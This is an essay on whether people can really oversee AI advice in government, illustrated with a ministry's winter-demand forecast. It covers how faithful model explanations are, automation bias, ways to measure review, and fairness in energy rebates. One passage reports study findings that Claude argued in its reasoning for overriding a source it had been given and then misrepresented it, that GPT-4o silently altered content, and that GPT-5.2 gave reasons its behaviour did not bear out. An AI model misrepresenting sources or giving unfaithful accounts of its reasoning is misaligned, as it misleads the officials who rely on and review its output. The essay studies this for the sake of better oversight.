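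Reading the whole trace would help less than a reviewer might hope. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a trace changed the probability of the model's final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model checked its own work looked almost the same, but one made no difference and the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a sign error. Other language models were rather poor at picking out the important steps from the text. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics problems, so the results may not carry over to a policy briefing, where it is even harder to define an important step.

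The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They object that planted hints exploit weaknesses which disappear as models improve, and they ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, another AI model, sees a model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to a similar one, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

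$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 20%, because the explanation removes a fifth of the observer's errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations written by other, stronger models, so the stated reasons do contain information.

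Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An official would have found nothing wrong with the first explanation and could have discovered the problem only by trying the swapped case.

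It is unclear whether a ministry can solve this by buying a larger model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among the commercial ones.

Tools that interpret a model's internal activity also do not seem to help much yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI observer three such tools, and none improved its predictions of how the model would respond to an edited prompt. They did not let the observer make the edit and look at the result, since that would have given away the answer. But a ministry is free to delete the sentence about the minister's preference, run the model thirty times, and see whether the recommendation changes.

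Some stated reasons are even easier to check. If a briefing dismisses batteries because no cost estimate exists, an official can look for one. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among several options and say what a rejected one lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the text the model was given. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi supplied it and asked again. In one group of models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not replicate in a second group.

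### Why a correct citation is not enough

A reader can check a cited source without knowing anything about the model, but a claim can be inaccurate even when its citation looks good. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models that write research reports. Their links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three qualities measured. Accuracy fell when the models searched more, while the citations looked as good as before.

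*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, describes a report that cited a real appeal judgment and stated that the court had treated a transfer of land rights as a gift. One of the parties had made that argument, and the court rejected it. The error would fool a hurried reader because the argument does appear in the judgment.

Models sometimes misreport a source they have been given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the traces of models that had to represent a source faithfully. For one set of sources, 65% of Claude's traces contained an argument for overriding the source, typically that it was misinformation, before the model misrepresented it. When GPT-4o failed, it typically changed the content without mentioning the change in its trace. An official who had only the finished summary would need to open the source to detect either kind of failure.

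A conclusion may not follow from its sources even when every citation is accurate. Suppose a briefing states that developers have applied for 5 GW of grid connections for data centres, correctly cites the register of applications, and concludes that peak demand will rise by 5 GW this winter. Some of those data centres will never be built, others will open in later years, and data centres seldom draw the full power their connections allow. A reviewer who checks the citation will find the 5 GW figure and may feel reassured.

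Checking citations also won't reveal what the model failed to find. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which tested one small model, warns that a model can score respectably on how well its cited pages support its text even when it has missed most of the relevant sources. In the ministry's case, the model might have missed the developers' own opening dates.

### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

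Experiments typically give people a mix of correct and wrong AI advice and vary whether it comes with an explanation. For oversight, the most important result is how often people reject the wrong advice.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were overpriced, and gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving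 the page. Some saw reasons for the verdict, and others saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty about it.

| Experiment | Wrong advice rejected, no explanation | Wrong advice rejected, with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (answers without sources) | 22% | 17% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 40% | 38% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | 64% | 61% |
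| Warren and colleagues, reasons for uncertainty | 64% | 68% |

The rows are not comparable, because the tasks differ and the first experiment deliberately used questions that most people get wrong. The differences in the last three rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The table does rule out a large improvement in catching errors, at least for these tasks.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure to spot bad advice. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but made people no better at spotting bad advice. Their decisions still improved on average because most of the advice was correct. A ministry that measured only average accuracy would conclude that explanations had improved its oversight. Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations brought no further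 gain.

People can also misunderstand an explanation, and experience with AI does not reliably prevent this. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience switched to the wrong suggestion most often when given written explanations (73.3% of the time). People with AI experience did so 36.9% of the time with written explanations, but 59.0% of the time with bar charts, the usual way to present Shapley values. Knowledge of the subject seems to help somewhat more. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on a tutoring task. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%. With written reasoning alone, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

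### When explanations do help

The best-known positive result comes from a maze experiment. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half of the participants, it also highlighted its route to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

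In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the highlighting made checking worthwhile, because following a line takes much less effort than solving a big maze alone. The benefit disappeared when the same route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw that version.

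People could easily check the helpful explanations against the maze itself. A reviewer cannot do this with a bar chart that attributes 2 GW to data centres, because there is nothing in view to compare the figure with. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, draws a similar lesson from earlier experiments, in which displays of feature attributions made people accept more advice, right or wrong, while explanations based on examples improved their decisions. Energy forecasters could probably use examples too, by showing the reviewer the most similar past winters and the actual demand in each.

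Access to evidence has a similar effect, provided that people use it. In the experiment with factual questions, adding sources to an unexplained answer raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 22% to 32%. With both sources and an explanation, the rate was 23%. People also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanation contradicted itself. An explanation can apparently lead people to examine less of the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those who had one.

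However, mazes are an easy test because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw, which a wrong energy forecast may not have.

Finally, a reviewer who sees a flaw still needs the authority and motivation to act on it, and an explanation provides neither. In the maze experiments, paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also made them accept wrong advice less often, which suggests that some of those paid 1 cent could have caught more errors.

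### An explanation is not evidence of reliability

An explanation describes how a model reached its forecast. A reviewer needs other methods to judge whether to believe the forecast.

The most direct test of a forecasting model is back-testing, in which modellers run the model on past winters, using only the information available at the time, and compare its forecasts with what happened. They can also check calibration, which means checking whether events occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a model gives a median forecast of each winter's peak, the actual peak should exceed it in about half of the winters.

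These checks are weak for annual peaks. Suppose the ministry has ten independent winters to test against. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the peak will exceed its median forecast in between two and eight of those winters about 98% of the time. But if the model forecasts too high, so that each peak has only a 30% chance of exceeding the median, the count will still fall in that range about 85% of the time. Testing thousands of daily forecasts instead is worthwhile, but a model that forecasts ordinary days well can still forecast the coldest evening in ten years badly.

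The ministry can also compare the forecast with a second model, as Ofgem recommends. This works only to the extent that the two models can be wrong independently, which people tend to forget. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate AI assessments of each car's photographs and its specifications. Participants followed the final advice more often when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate in those cases.

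The standby power station example shows that a faithful explanation can accompany an unreliable forecast. Suppose developers reported their new data centres to the ministry, the network companies reported the same sites, and a modeller added the two lists together. Half of the data-centre growth in the model is then a duplicate. The model still forecasts 60 GW, and SHAP still attributes 3 GW to cold weather and 2 GW to data centres. The explanation is faithful to the model, and if a tester removes the data centres, the forecast falls by 3 GW, as the model's structure implies.

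If the model responds smoothly between its four earlier forecasts, the correct input would produce a forecast of 58.5 GW, and the chart would show 2.5 GW for cold weather and 1 GW for data centres.

| | Data centres entered twice | Data centres entered once |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 60 GW | 58.5 GW |
| Chance of a shortfall without the station | 69% | 40% |
| Chance of a shortfall with it | 31% | 11% |

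The ministry might still want the station at 40%, but that would be a different decision. A 2 GW bar looks normal to a reviewer who doesn't know that it should be 1 GW. Back-testing wouldn't catch the mistake either, since the lists for earlier winters contained no duplicates, and a second model would repeat it if it used the same spreadsheet. To catch it, somebody would have to match the two lists site by site.

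### Debugging models and contesting decisions

Defenders of explanations can fairly reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people. A participant who sees one explanation and can only accept or reject the advice is in a much weaker position than an analyst who can rerun the model, look at hundreds of cases and follow up anything odd. LIME showed that a classifier was relying on message headers, and renaming two parameters revealed the source of Gemma's error. In the duplicate example, an analyst who sees 2 GW for data centres might well ask which sites that includes. The answer would lead to the two lists, even though the explanation alone would not have revealed the error.

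This reply is a convincing case for giving explanations to modellers and analysts, along with the time and access to investigate. It also fits the modest view in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* that explanations are signals to use alongside debugging, validation and verification. It is a much weaker case for giving explanations to a minister with a one-page summary. There is also some evidence that experts want this kind of help. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every one, found this ineffective and frustrating, and asked for more insight into how the AI made its decisions. The workshops didn't measure whether explanations would have helped them find more errors.

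Explanations can also help outsiders contest a decision. Lumbroso distinguishes reasons that a third party can read, reasons that come with a statement of what would overturn them, and reasons that somebody can check against what the system does. Many official explanations are only of the first kind. Lumbroso proposes that every important choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it. The condition might be false or made up, but critics can at least test it.

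For the standby station, the ministry could state publicly that it would not have paid if the forecast had been 59 GW or lower, and that the forecast would fall to 59 GW if a third of the planned data centres did not open in time. A consumer group that found that half of the listed data centres were duplicates could then show that, by its own criteria, the ministry should have decided differently. The group would need the list of sites, which developers may well want to keep confidential.

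## When review becomes a formality, and how to measure it

A reviewer can have a faithful explanation and the authority to act on it, and still approve nearly everything. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and in theory had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong one. The EDPS reports that many processed notices without properly reviewing them, because management's targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

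Most of the evidence on why review becomes a formality comes from laboratory tasks and decisions about individuals, with some from grid control rooms. Very little comes from policy advice, so applying it to a winter forecast takes some guesswork.

### Automation bias

In a classic aviation experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events when it failed to prompt them (omission errors) and followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments (commission errors).

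Professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2023 study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

It is less clear that officials trust a machine more than a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, all on decisions about individuals. In the first, 605 people received the same prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had the same result, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whoever gave it, which the paper calls selective adherence. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither greater trust in the algorithm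 nor selective adherence. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had broken shortly before, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made officials more alert.

These results don't rule out over-reliance, since people may defer too much to experts as well. Selective adherence may also occur in policy advice. An official who already wants the standby power station has little reason to question a forecast of 60 GW, but would probably question one of 55 GW.

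The most encouraging evidence comes from a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who used a risk score to screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. They followed the tool less often when the score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also compare the score with the caller's account. An energy analyst whose only information about data centres comes from the forecasting model has nothing to compare the forecast with.

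### How people and AI perform together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked beyond automation bias and examined whether people and AI do better together than either would alone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does.

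The study measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This shortfall was 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

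| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. If so, review will work worst on the tasks where a ministry most wants to use AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026, limited to generative AI and covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Almost all the studies were new, but the earlier pattern held. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, and its confidence interval (0.18 to 0.52) overlaps the earlier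 one, so it is weak evidence that the shortfall has grown. Unlike the earlier analysis, the update found larger gains over unaided people when the AI explained its output, but those gains do not measure how well people catch the AI's errors.

These averages don't settle whether human oversight is worthwhile, for two reasons. The analysis identifies the better performer after the results are in, but a ministry doesn't know in advance whether its analysts or its model will do better this winter. The averages also treat all errors alike, while a ministry might accept slightly worse results on ordinary days to avoid a disaster.

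A third objection is that the experiments gave people no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies gave that feedback. In those, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.12, while in the others they fell short by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without. No study assigned feedback at random and the gain rests on 24 results, so the benefit of feedback is at best a promising hypothesis.

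If this is right, it is bad news for policy advice, where reviewers get little feedback. Someone who reviews one winter forecast a year would need thirty years to see as many cases as a participant in one of these experiments saw in one session.

### Workload

Complex tasks and time pressure may both increase over-reliance, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. One sign of rising workload in Britain is the tenfold increase in balancing instructions from NESO's control room, to over 200,000 by June 2025. The UK government does not say what period that figure covers, but it is almost certainly a month. Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations, writes in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the control room took over 200,000 actions in June 2026 alone. That averages about one every 13 seconds.

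The number of instructions has grown much faster than the work of issuing them. NESO's *Skip rates* page explains that since December 2023, engineers have been able to send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small generators with one command. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, instructions to batteries rose by 1,347% but the energy involved rose by only 425%, so the average instruction involved little more than a third as much energy. NESO adds that the new platform reduced the number of manual instructions. But an engineer who sends 300 instructions at once can judge only whether the batch looks sensible, not whether each instruction is right.

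All of this concerns operations and doesn't show how many briefings a ministry's analysts have to read. But tools for policy advice can create a similar problem, because they produce output much faster than anyone can check it. Consult sorted 50,000 responses in two hours, and an official would need almost 17 hours to reread 1% of them at two minutes each.

### Rare errors and fading skills

People become less vigilant when they watch for something that rarely happens, an effect the EDPS calls well documented in supervisory work. Improving a tool can therefore make its reviewer less vigilant. If one advisory in twenty is flawed, a reviewer who reads one every working day should encounter a flaw about once a month. If developers improve the tool until one in 120 is flawed, the time between flaws grows to about six months, and every suspicion the reviewer has in between turns out to be a false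 alarm.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge thought operators could at most judge whether the machine's decisions were acceptable in general terms, because they could not follow its calculations in real time. A policy analyst has more time than a control-room operator, but still can't follow the calculations behind 30,000 simulated winters.

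Skills also fade without practice. In 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to fly manually after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. They failed to recognise a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The EDPS attributes this partly to inadequate training combined with reliance on automation. The UK government worries about a slower version in the energy system, where staff keep formal accountability but lose the ability to challenge decisions or diagnose failures. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but it could plausibly happen if machine learning took over the demand-forecast updates that NESO's staff make by hand, because after some years few people would remember what a suspicious update looks like.

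### Relying on the tool's own summary

A reviewer who reads only the tool's summary may catch a wrong statement that contradicts something they know, but will rarely notice what the summary leaves out. The tool's output can also determine which cases get a proper review. In a recruitment example from the ICO, a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with one click because the automated score was low. A human made both decisions but gave little thought to the second. Similarly, analysts in a foreign ministry might argue for an hour over each country that an early-warning system flags and never discuss the others. An audit of only the flagged countries would find excellent review and miss that the other countries got none.

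### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

A reviewer who suspects a flaw often risks more personally by raising it than by staying silent. Someone who overrides a correct forecast has visibly made a mistake alone, while someone who accepts a wrong one can point to the model and to everyone else who accepted it.

Suppose the reviewer thinks the forecast is flawed with probability *p*. Let *B* be the blame for wrongly overriding it and *A* the blame for wrongly accepting it. A reviewer who cares only about blame will override when

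$$p > \frac{B}{A+B}$$

A reviewer who is blamed equally for missing a flaw and for wrongly overriding the AI will speak up when a flaw is more likely than not. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, the reviewer will stay silent until at least 80% sure of a flaw, and few reviewers are that sure when judging a forecast of next January.

Managers can face the same incentive. The EDPS reports that in the Polish employment offices where staff rarely overrode the profiling software, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overriding it because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and notes that this matters for experts in the public eye. The effect presumably depends on whether people must answer for the quality of their judgment or only for departing from the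 software's output.

A tool's design can affect how responsible its reviewer feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency, participants saw six actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI either left all six available or disabled those that looked unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

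People with one available action felt less morally responsible when the drone crashed than people in any other group. They also chose faster and more accurately, unsurprisingly, since the available action was always the right one in the first nine emergencies. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. People rarely used their power to refuse, and the group with one action did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. The paper is inconsistent about whether the responsibility moved to the AI. Its abstract reports no change, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

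The participants were online and rated their own feelings about an imaginary drone, so the study is weak evidence about how people in a ministry would feel. But a submission that asks a minister to "approve or reject" a single recommendation closely resembles the one-action screen. If the finding carries over, that minister would feel less responsible for the result than one who had to choose between two real options.

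### Review time and override rates

A ministry that wants to know whether its review is a formality will probably start with the data it already has. Suppose a tool produces 240 advisories a year, each recommending how much reserve power to buy for the coming days. Twelve of them are flawed, and one analyst reviews all 240.

The software logs how long the analyst spends on each advisory. Two hours a week over 48 weeks would allow 24 minutes for each of 240 advisories. A typical time of 40 seconds would be strong evidence that the analyst wasn't checking anything, but 24 minutes would prove very little, because the analyst could have been answering email with the advisory open. A more informative test is whether the analyst spends longer when the stakes are higher or the forecast is unusual.

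The override rate is the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. It is easy to compute, and auditors like it. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That doesn't prove their review was a formality, because if 5% of the recommendations were wrong, a perfect reviewer would also have followed 95%.

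The override rate reveals little about the quality of review, as the example of the invented ministry shows. A hurried analyst who catches 25% of the flawed advisories and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones rejects 3 flawed and 11.4 sound advisories in an average year, or 6% of the total. A careful analyst who caught nine flawed advisories would have the same override rate, and so would somebody who rejected 6% at random and caught 0.7.

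| Reviewer | Flawed advisories rejected (of 12) | Sound advisories rejected (of 228) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Rejects at random | 0.7 | 13.7 | 6% |
| Hurried | 3 | 11.4 | 6% |
| Careful | 9 | 5.4 | 6% |
| Perfect | 12 | 0 | 5% |

An override rate of zero should worry the ministry, because some advisories are bound to be flawed. The rate cannot distinguish meaningful review from a formality among reviewers who override at least some advisories.

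Grid operators have had the same difficulty interpreting the rate of "skips", which occur when the control room gives an instruction although a cheaper one was available. A skip departs from the cheapest option rather than from an AI's advice, but it raises the same question of whether the engineer had a good reason. Some skips are unavoidable, for instance when a power line is full. NESO's initial analysis, covering a few days in November 2024, found a skip rate of 20–25% for offers of extra supply. The consultancy LCP Delta, which used a narrower set of actions and data from earlier that year, put it at 46%. NESO has since put considerable effort into recording why each skip happened, because the rate alone could not show which ones to avoid.

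The ministry could likewise ask an independent expert to re-examine the analyst's decisions. About 21% of the hurried analyst's overrides would turn out to be justified, compared with 63% of the careful analyst's, which is a much more useful comparison. Checking the approvals is harder because so few of them contain missed flaws. If the expert re-examined 50 of the roughly 226 advisories the hurried analyst approved, there would be a 10% chance of finding none of the nine missed flaws. For the careful analyst, who missed three, the chance would be 47%. A sample with no detected flaws is therefore reassuring but far from conclusive, and both checks assume that the expert can recognise a flaw.

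### Seeded-error tests

Planting known errors avoids that assumption. Security screening already does this with threat image projection, which adds fictional threats to real X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one. The EDPS suggests something similar for people who oversee automated decisions.

Suppose the ministry slips 20 flawed advisories into the year's work and the analyst catches five. The best estimate of the catch rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 49%. If the analyst catches 15, the interval runs from 51% to 91%. So 20 errors are barely enough to distinguish a bad reviewer from a good one, and too few to reliably rank reviewers who are closer together. If one analyst's true catch rate is 40% and another's is 60%, the worse one will equal or beat the better one on this test about 13% of the time.

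A small test is much better at detecting when review is a complete formality. An analyst who catches 25% of errors would miss all 20 errors in a test only about once in 300 tests, so a score of zero is hard to explain by chance.

The ministry cannot easily plant enough errors to measure the analyst's catch rate precisely. Estimating a 25% catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 72 planted errors. Mixed in with 240 real advisories, these would make up nearly a quarter of everything the analyst saw. Even 20 would raise the share of flawed advisories from 5% to about 12%. People are more vigilant when errors are common, so the test would probably overstate the analyst's usual catch rate.

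The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A misplaced decimal point in a forecast is easy to invent and easy to catch. A forecast that counts the same data centres twice because they appear on two lists would be a far better test. Such errors are harder to think of, since a ministry that could list its likely errors would presumably have fixed most of them. The ministry must also make sure that no one acts on a planted error that reviewers miss.

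### Separating skill from caution

A high catch rate can reflect good judgment or mere suspicion, since an analyst who rejected everything would score 20 out of 20. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, separates the two. In this theory, each advisory gives the reviewer some level of suspicion. Flawed advisories produce more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a personal threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the distance between their averages is

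$$d' = z(\text{share of flawed advice rejected}) - z(\text{share of sound advice rejected})$$

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The result, called *d*′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells flawed advice from sound advice. It is 0 for the random reviewer, 0.97 for the hurried analyst and 2.66 for the careful one, although all three have the same override rate.

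If a manager told the hurried analyst to challenge the tool more often, the threshold would fall but *d*′ would stay at 0.97. If the analyst now rejected 20% of sound advisories, the formula implies a catch rate of 55%. The ministry would stop 6.6 flaws a year instead of 3, but would reject about 34 more sound advisories. That change is worthwhile only if missing a flaw does more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a sound advisory. To catch more flaws without the extra rejections, the analyst would need to get better at recognising flaws, which probably takes more time or information.

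A *d*′ calculated from a small test is imprecise. With five catches out of 20, and taking the 5% rejection rate for sound advice as known, *d*′ could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6.

### One-off policy decisions

The ministry can measure its review of reserve advisories because there are 240 of them and someone can usually establish later which were flawed. Review of the October decision on the standby power station is harder to measure because the decision happens once a year at most, and the forecast, the prices and perhaps the minister differ each time.

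An override rate is meaningless for a decision made once a year. If the minister rejects the advice in one year out of five, the rate is 20%, but nobody can tell from five decisions whether that is too high. Signal detection fails too, both because there are too few decisions and because experts may never agree on which advice was flawed. Calculating *d*′ for the daily advisories wouldn't settle the matter either, because an analyst who quickly spots an odd forecast for Thursday may be poor at judging whether developers will open their data centres by December.

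Review time is still a fairly good measure in policy work, at least as a minimum test. If the file shows that nobody opened the model's input data before the minister signed, then nobody checked the inputs, however good the discussion was. Records of what changed between the first draft and the final submission are also worth keeping, although even a long list of changes may consist mostly of punctuation edits.

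Seeded errors carry over best as a rehearsal, in which the ministry plants an error, such as the duplicated list of data centres, in last year's papers and gives them to a team that hasn't seen them. One trial cannot establish a catch rate, but it provides some evidence of how good the team is. Suppose the ministry thinks its team is equally likely to be good, catching 75% of such errors, or poor, catching 25%. If the team catches the planted error, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 75%. If it catches a second, unrelated error, the chance rises to 90%.

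The rehearsal should continue until somebody playing the minister has made a decision. If a good team notices 75% of flaws and reports 70% of those, and half of its reports change the decision, as in the earlier data-centre example, it will correct the outcome only about 26% of the time. A test that ended with the analyst's review would have scored the team at 75%, because it would not have counted the flaws that went unreported or the reports that changed nothing.

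## Fairness in AI policy advice

An analyst who catches every numerical error in a forecast can still approve an unfair policy. The forecast may be equally accurate for every group and place, while the policy it supports distributes costs and benefits unfairly. Even a policy that distributes them fairly may give the people affected no say. Testing a forecast for bias therefore addresses only part of the problem.

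Most of the evidence here comes from tools that select households or villages for support. The main experiment on reviewers concerns hiring and lending.

### Who pays for the standby power station

Suppose the ministry's forecast of peak demand is off by 2% on average in every region, and is no more likely to be too high in rich regions than in poor ones, so it passes a test of equal accuracy. The ministry then spends £100 million keeping the power station on standby, and recovers the money by adding £4 to each of 25 million household bills.

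The £4 takes a much larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. UK government economists allow for this with equity weights, which count a pound as worth more to people who have less money. BEIS's *Warm Home Discount* (2022), an impact assessment by what was then Britain's energy department, gives a pound a weight of 5.28 in the poorest tenth of households and 0.28 in the richest. With these weights, the £4 counts as about £21 for the poorest tenth and £1.12 for the richest, and the whole £100 million levy counts as a loss of £149 million. If the ministry charged households in proportion to their incomes instead, the weighted loss would fall to about £91 million, with no change in the forecast's accuracy.

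The ministry must also decide whose supply to cut first if a shortage remains. A planning model that minimises lost economic output would tend to disconnect poor residential districts before business districts. Rotating three-hour cuts through every district looks fairer, but these cuts are much more dangerous for people who depend on electric oxygen machines than for others. A reviewer whose only job is to check the demand forecast would have no reason to raise these issues.

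### Estimating who needs help with heating

From 2022 to 2025, the British government used a model to help decide which poor households in England and Wales got £150 off their energy bills. The rebate, called the Warm Home Discount, is meant to reduce fuel poverty. In England, a household is fuel poor if it has a low income and lives in a home with a poor energy-efficiency rating. The government cannot identify these households directly from its records. It gave the rebate to pensioners on a particular benefit, and to other households on means-tested benefits only if the model gave their home a high enough energy-cost score.

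The model adds values for a home's type, age and floor area. BEIS estimated these values with a linear regression on survey data, so the model is much simpler than most AI and anybody can follow its arithmetic. It estimates that a 90-square-metre semi-detached house has energy costs of about £1,120 a year if it was built in 1990 and about £1,160 if it was built in 1980. The scheme's eligibility statement, also titled *Warm Home Discount* (2022), came with a table showing which of the 528 combinations of type, age and size counted as high cost.

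Despite this openness, the model was inaccurate for some homes. The three characteristics explained slightly less than half of the variation in energy costs (adjusted R-squared of 0.47, on a logarithmic scale). A draughty flat with old electric heaters got the same score as a well-insulated flat of the same size and age. 12% of low-income households in flats counted as high cost, compared with 89% of those in detached houses. Flats generally lose less heat, but the model could not use insulation or heating to identify the expensive ones.

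The model also did not account for who lived in the home. BEIS cited a survey in which households with a long-term sick or disabled member heated their homes for an hour longer per day, but it lacked the household-level data to include this in the model. The reform also stopped using disability benefits as a criterion. As a result, BEIS expected the number of households on disability benefits that received the rebate to fall from 810,000 to 520,000, even though extra funding would raise total recipients from about 2 million to 2.8 million.

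BEIS had a reasonable defence. Disability benefits do not depend on income, and only about 14% of the recipients who fell outside the scheme's low-income group were fuel poor, compared with 41% of those inside it. BEIS also expected 160,000 more rebates to go to households where someone had a long-term illness or disability, a broader group than those on disability benefits. Whether the reform was unfair to disabled people therefore depends on who counts as disabled, and on whether needing more heat counts as needing more help.

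### What changed without the model

In 2025, the government dropped the modelled threshold and opened the rebate to all households on the qualifying benefits. DESNZ's *Expanding the Warm Home Discount Scheme 2025/26* (2025), an impact assessment by the current energy department, estimated the effects for Great Britain:

| | With the threshold | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Households receiving the rebate | 3.4 million | 6.1 million |
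| Recipients who are fuel poor | 35% | 25% |
| Fuel-poor households that receive the rebate | 30% | 45% |
| Annual cost to the average household with gas and electricity | £22 | £37 |

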